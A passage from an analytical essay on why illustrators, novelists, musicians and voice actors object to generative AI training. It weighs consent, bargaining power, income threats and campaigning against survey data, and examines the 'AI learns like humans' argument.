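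But the surveys found similar views about permission. In the largest group in Adobe's survey, the 41% who are open to AI but undecided, 92% said that developers shouldn't train on artists' work without consent. Adobe sells image generators and has no reason to exaggerate this, so I'd trust its figure more than the same one from a union.

### Four possible explanations

One explanation is that AI developers in all four media copy works in bulk to train their models, so a songwriter and an illustrator have the same reason to feel robbed. People who like the tools demand permission nearly as often as people who hate them, which fits this explanation. It doesn't explain why some groups are calmer than others. AI developers trained on programmers' code in much the same way, yet the programmers in Kyi and colleagues' interviews felt less threatened than the writers and artists. All seven programmers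 had salaried jobs, which may matter more than their profession. Programmers may also feel less secure now than they did then.

Bulk copying doesn't explain all of the voice actors' complaints either, because many actors lose control of their voices through contracts. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) reports that actors find vague terms about AI, hidden clauses that allow replication, and "no-AI" clauses that don't work. They also sign non-disclosure agreements that protect the producer but not the actors.

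Those contracts fit another explanation, that individual creators everywhere have less power than the companies they deal with. A software engineer told Kyi and colleagues that employees couldn't really stop their company from training on their code. Of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' study, 57% thought AI had reduced their individual bargaining power, and only 12% belonged to a labour organisation in their field. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) summarises earlier interviews in which writers worried more about power imbalances than about the technology. This lack of power also explains why creators complain about their own side, as the session musicians did when their union sued the record labels.

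Weak bargaining power can't explain why Disney and Universal make the same complaint, since both have plenty of lawyers. It also can't explain the timing, because illustrators and novelists had little bargaining power long before 2022.

The threat to income is newer, and economists have found some evidence for it in measured falls in freelance writing and design work. It explains why creators complain about competition and why freelancers are more worried than employees. In a spring 2026 survey of about 300 Japanese illustrators, designers and other visual creators, 22% said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

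But income can't be the whole explanation, because a fair price wouldn't settle the matter for many creators. Four in five of the Australians objected to training even for payment. In Lovato and colleagues' survey, half the artists wanted no money. Lovato and colleagues conclude that these artists cared about who profits, but this is true of only somewhat more than half of them. Of all respondents, 29% wanted no pay as long as companies, or anybody else, didn't profit either, while 22% wanted no pay and set no such condition. Most of the queer artists in the interview study disliked AI, although only one of them lived mainly from art.

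Adobe's figures separate the two complaints more clearly. They show the share of each profession that saw AI as a threat to it, and the share that strongly agreed that developers need artists' consent:

| Profession | AI is a threat | Strongly agree on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Video professionals | 26% | 32% |
| Graphic designers | 22% | 40% |
| Photographers | 20% | 39% |
| Illustrators and artists | 17% | 48% |

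Video professionals felt the most threatened and cared the least about consent, while illustrators felt the least threatened and cared the most. Four professions are too few to prove much, but this pattern is evidence against the idea that people demand consent only because they fear for their jobs.

The last explanation is joint campaigning. The Human Artistry Campaign, an American coalition, calls for permission, appropriate payment and traceable use of protected works (*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, 2026). Its supporters include the Writers Guild of America and the record labels' trade body. The British groups released their joint report about a week after the American coalition criticised AI companies (Publishers Weekly, *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*). Those groups already worked together in the Creators' Rights Alliance, which also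 includes the National Union of Journalists (The Freelance, *This is for the future of humanity*). The British government had given them a common target by proposing to let AI companies mine any work whose owner hadn't opted out.

Campaigning explains why a photographer and a composer use the same phrases and why their organisations publish on the same day, but not where the grievance came from. Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued the image companies in January 2023, two months before the Human Artistry Campaign began. More than nine in ten of the undecided creators in Adobe's survey also want consent, though they aren't obvious campaigners.

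Bulk copying without permission explains the most, because it accounts for the one demand nearly all creators share. The threat to income explains which creators worry about competition and how strongly. Weak bargaining power mostly explains why creators don't expect to get what they want just by asking.

### What is particular to each group

Illustrators worry about style. Lovato and colleagues asked artists who should own a picture that somebody else had used AI to make, recognisably in the artist's style. Of those surveyed, 41% agreed that the artist should, 39% the user and 27% the company behind the model (people could agree with more than one). So artists are divided over whether a style belongs to anybody, and copyright does not protect it.

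Illustrators also have to prove that they didn't use a generator. One told Jiang and colleagues that art directors blacklist anyone they catch with AI art. Another now records the process of making most pieces in case someone makes a false accusation.

For voice actors and performers, the loss is more personal, because AI can copy the performers themselves and not only their work. The Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter alleges that the train company ScotRail used her voice in AI-generated announcements without proper consent. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) points out that passengers don't know that the voice is synthetic or that it derives from hers. Crediting her would help little, since it would tie her name to announcements she never agreed to make. Some actors also distrust cloning deals that their union has approved, because a clone made with consent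 can still take their future work.

In the Cambridge survey, 59% of novelists said they knew that developers had used their work to train language models without permission or payment. Their certainty is easier to explain than the 99% in the joint report, because authors can look up their own titles in the searchable lists of pirated books that *The Atlantic* has put online.

Novelists may also lose their living to AI before it can write a good novel. The median British author earned £7,000 from writing in 2022, so many rely on copywriting or translation, and Collett says that this work is "rapidly drying up". Within fiction, two thirds of Collett's respondents thought romance writers were extremely threatened, a larger share than for thriller or crime writers.

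Musicians fear for their streaming income because every genuine play of a generated track slightly reduces what they receive. The loss is tiny so far, and public taste may slow its growth. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports research by the data company Luminate in which net interest in AI-made music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. A negative figure means more people felt uncomfortable with it than comfortable. That dislike helps musicians only if services label the tracks, since few listeners can recognize them by ear.

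### Creators who use the tools

Many creators use generators, often while objecting to how companies trained them. A third of the novelists Collett surveyed used AI, mainly to look things up, but 97% were extremely negative about letting it write a whole novel. An earlier survey by GEMA and its French counterpart Sacem covered more than 15,000 German and French music creators. Of these, 35% used AI in their music, and 71% feared it could stop music creators from making a living.

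Musicians mostly accept software that helps with routine tasks. In a survey by Muse Group, a music software company, 70% accepted AI for cleaning up recordings, while 41% rejected training on other people's work without permission. In a survey of 1,021 AI users by the music app Moises, about 71% used AI to separate the voice or instruments in a recording, and 24% used it to generate whole songs from a prompt. Both companies sell such tools, so their customers are probably keener on AI than most musicians.

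Visual artists who use AI often choose generators trained on licensed pictures, such as Adobe's Firefly. One of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees believed that AI had kept hand-drawn lines consistent from frame to frame in an animated Spider-Man film. She praised this use because artists had chosen the style and left the repetitive work to AI. An illustrator and printer in Jiang and colleagues' survey welcomed AI because it had brought in customers who wanted something handmade.

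The youngest adults are among the least keen on AI. Only 39% of American creative professionals aged 18 to 24 told Adobe they were excited about it, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. Muse Group found the most opposition among its youngest musicians. People at the start of a career have the most to lose if AI takes over junior work. Some told Adobe they wanted to learn by making their own mistakes.

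### Didn't earlier artists learn from others too?

Developers reply to the whole complaint by pointing out that everyone learns to paint, write or play by studying other people's work, and nobody pays everyone who influenced them. They argue that if a person needs no permission to learn, a company shouldn't need permission to train. Some artists agree. *Answering the AI Question*, from Arts Law, an Australian legal service for artists, quotes a respondent who saw no need for payment if a work had only a small influence on the output and the company was open about how it made the output. But three quarters of respondents thought that developers should pay.

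The reply works well for style. An illustrator who learned by copying her heroes can't easily object that somebody else has learned from her.

The comparison with human learning works less well for the copying itself. A student looks at a picture, whereas a developer makes and stores a complete copy. The US Copyright Office noted in its 2025 report that learning doesn't excuse all copying by people either, since a student who wants to read a library's books has to borrow or buy them and can't copy them all. Resembling learning therefore isn't enough to exempt training from needing permission, though whether training is lawful depends on the other fair use factors.

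Creators most often cite scale as the difference between AI training and human learning, and judges disagree about it. Judge Chhabria rejected Judge Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching children to write, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He is right about the effect, but a music college that trained thousands of guitarists would also make life harder for existing guitarists, and nobody would accuse it of theft. Scale is therefore better evidence of harm than of wrongdoing.

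Writers also describe learning as an exchange. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* summarises interviews in which writers supported the idea of "creative chains", where each writer draws on earlier ones and gives later ones something to draw on. A young novelist buys books, recommends them and eventually writes some that others learn from. A company that sells access to a model uses earlier writers' work, but whether its users contribute anything to later writers depends on what they make. This is a reasonable moral objection, though a court would struggle to apply it.

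Music producers interviewed for *MixAssist* (2025) disagreed more about imitation than about learning. One disliked software that lets people "sound like someone else so much" without that person's consent. US copyright law allows a human guitarist to imitate another player's sound without consent, but learning to do so takes years of practice.
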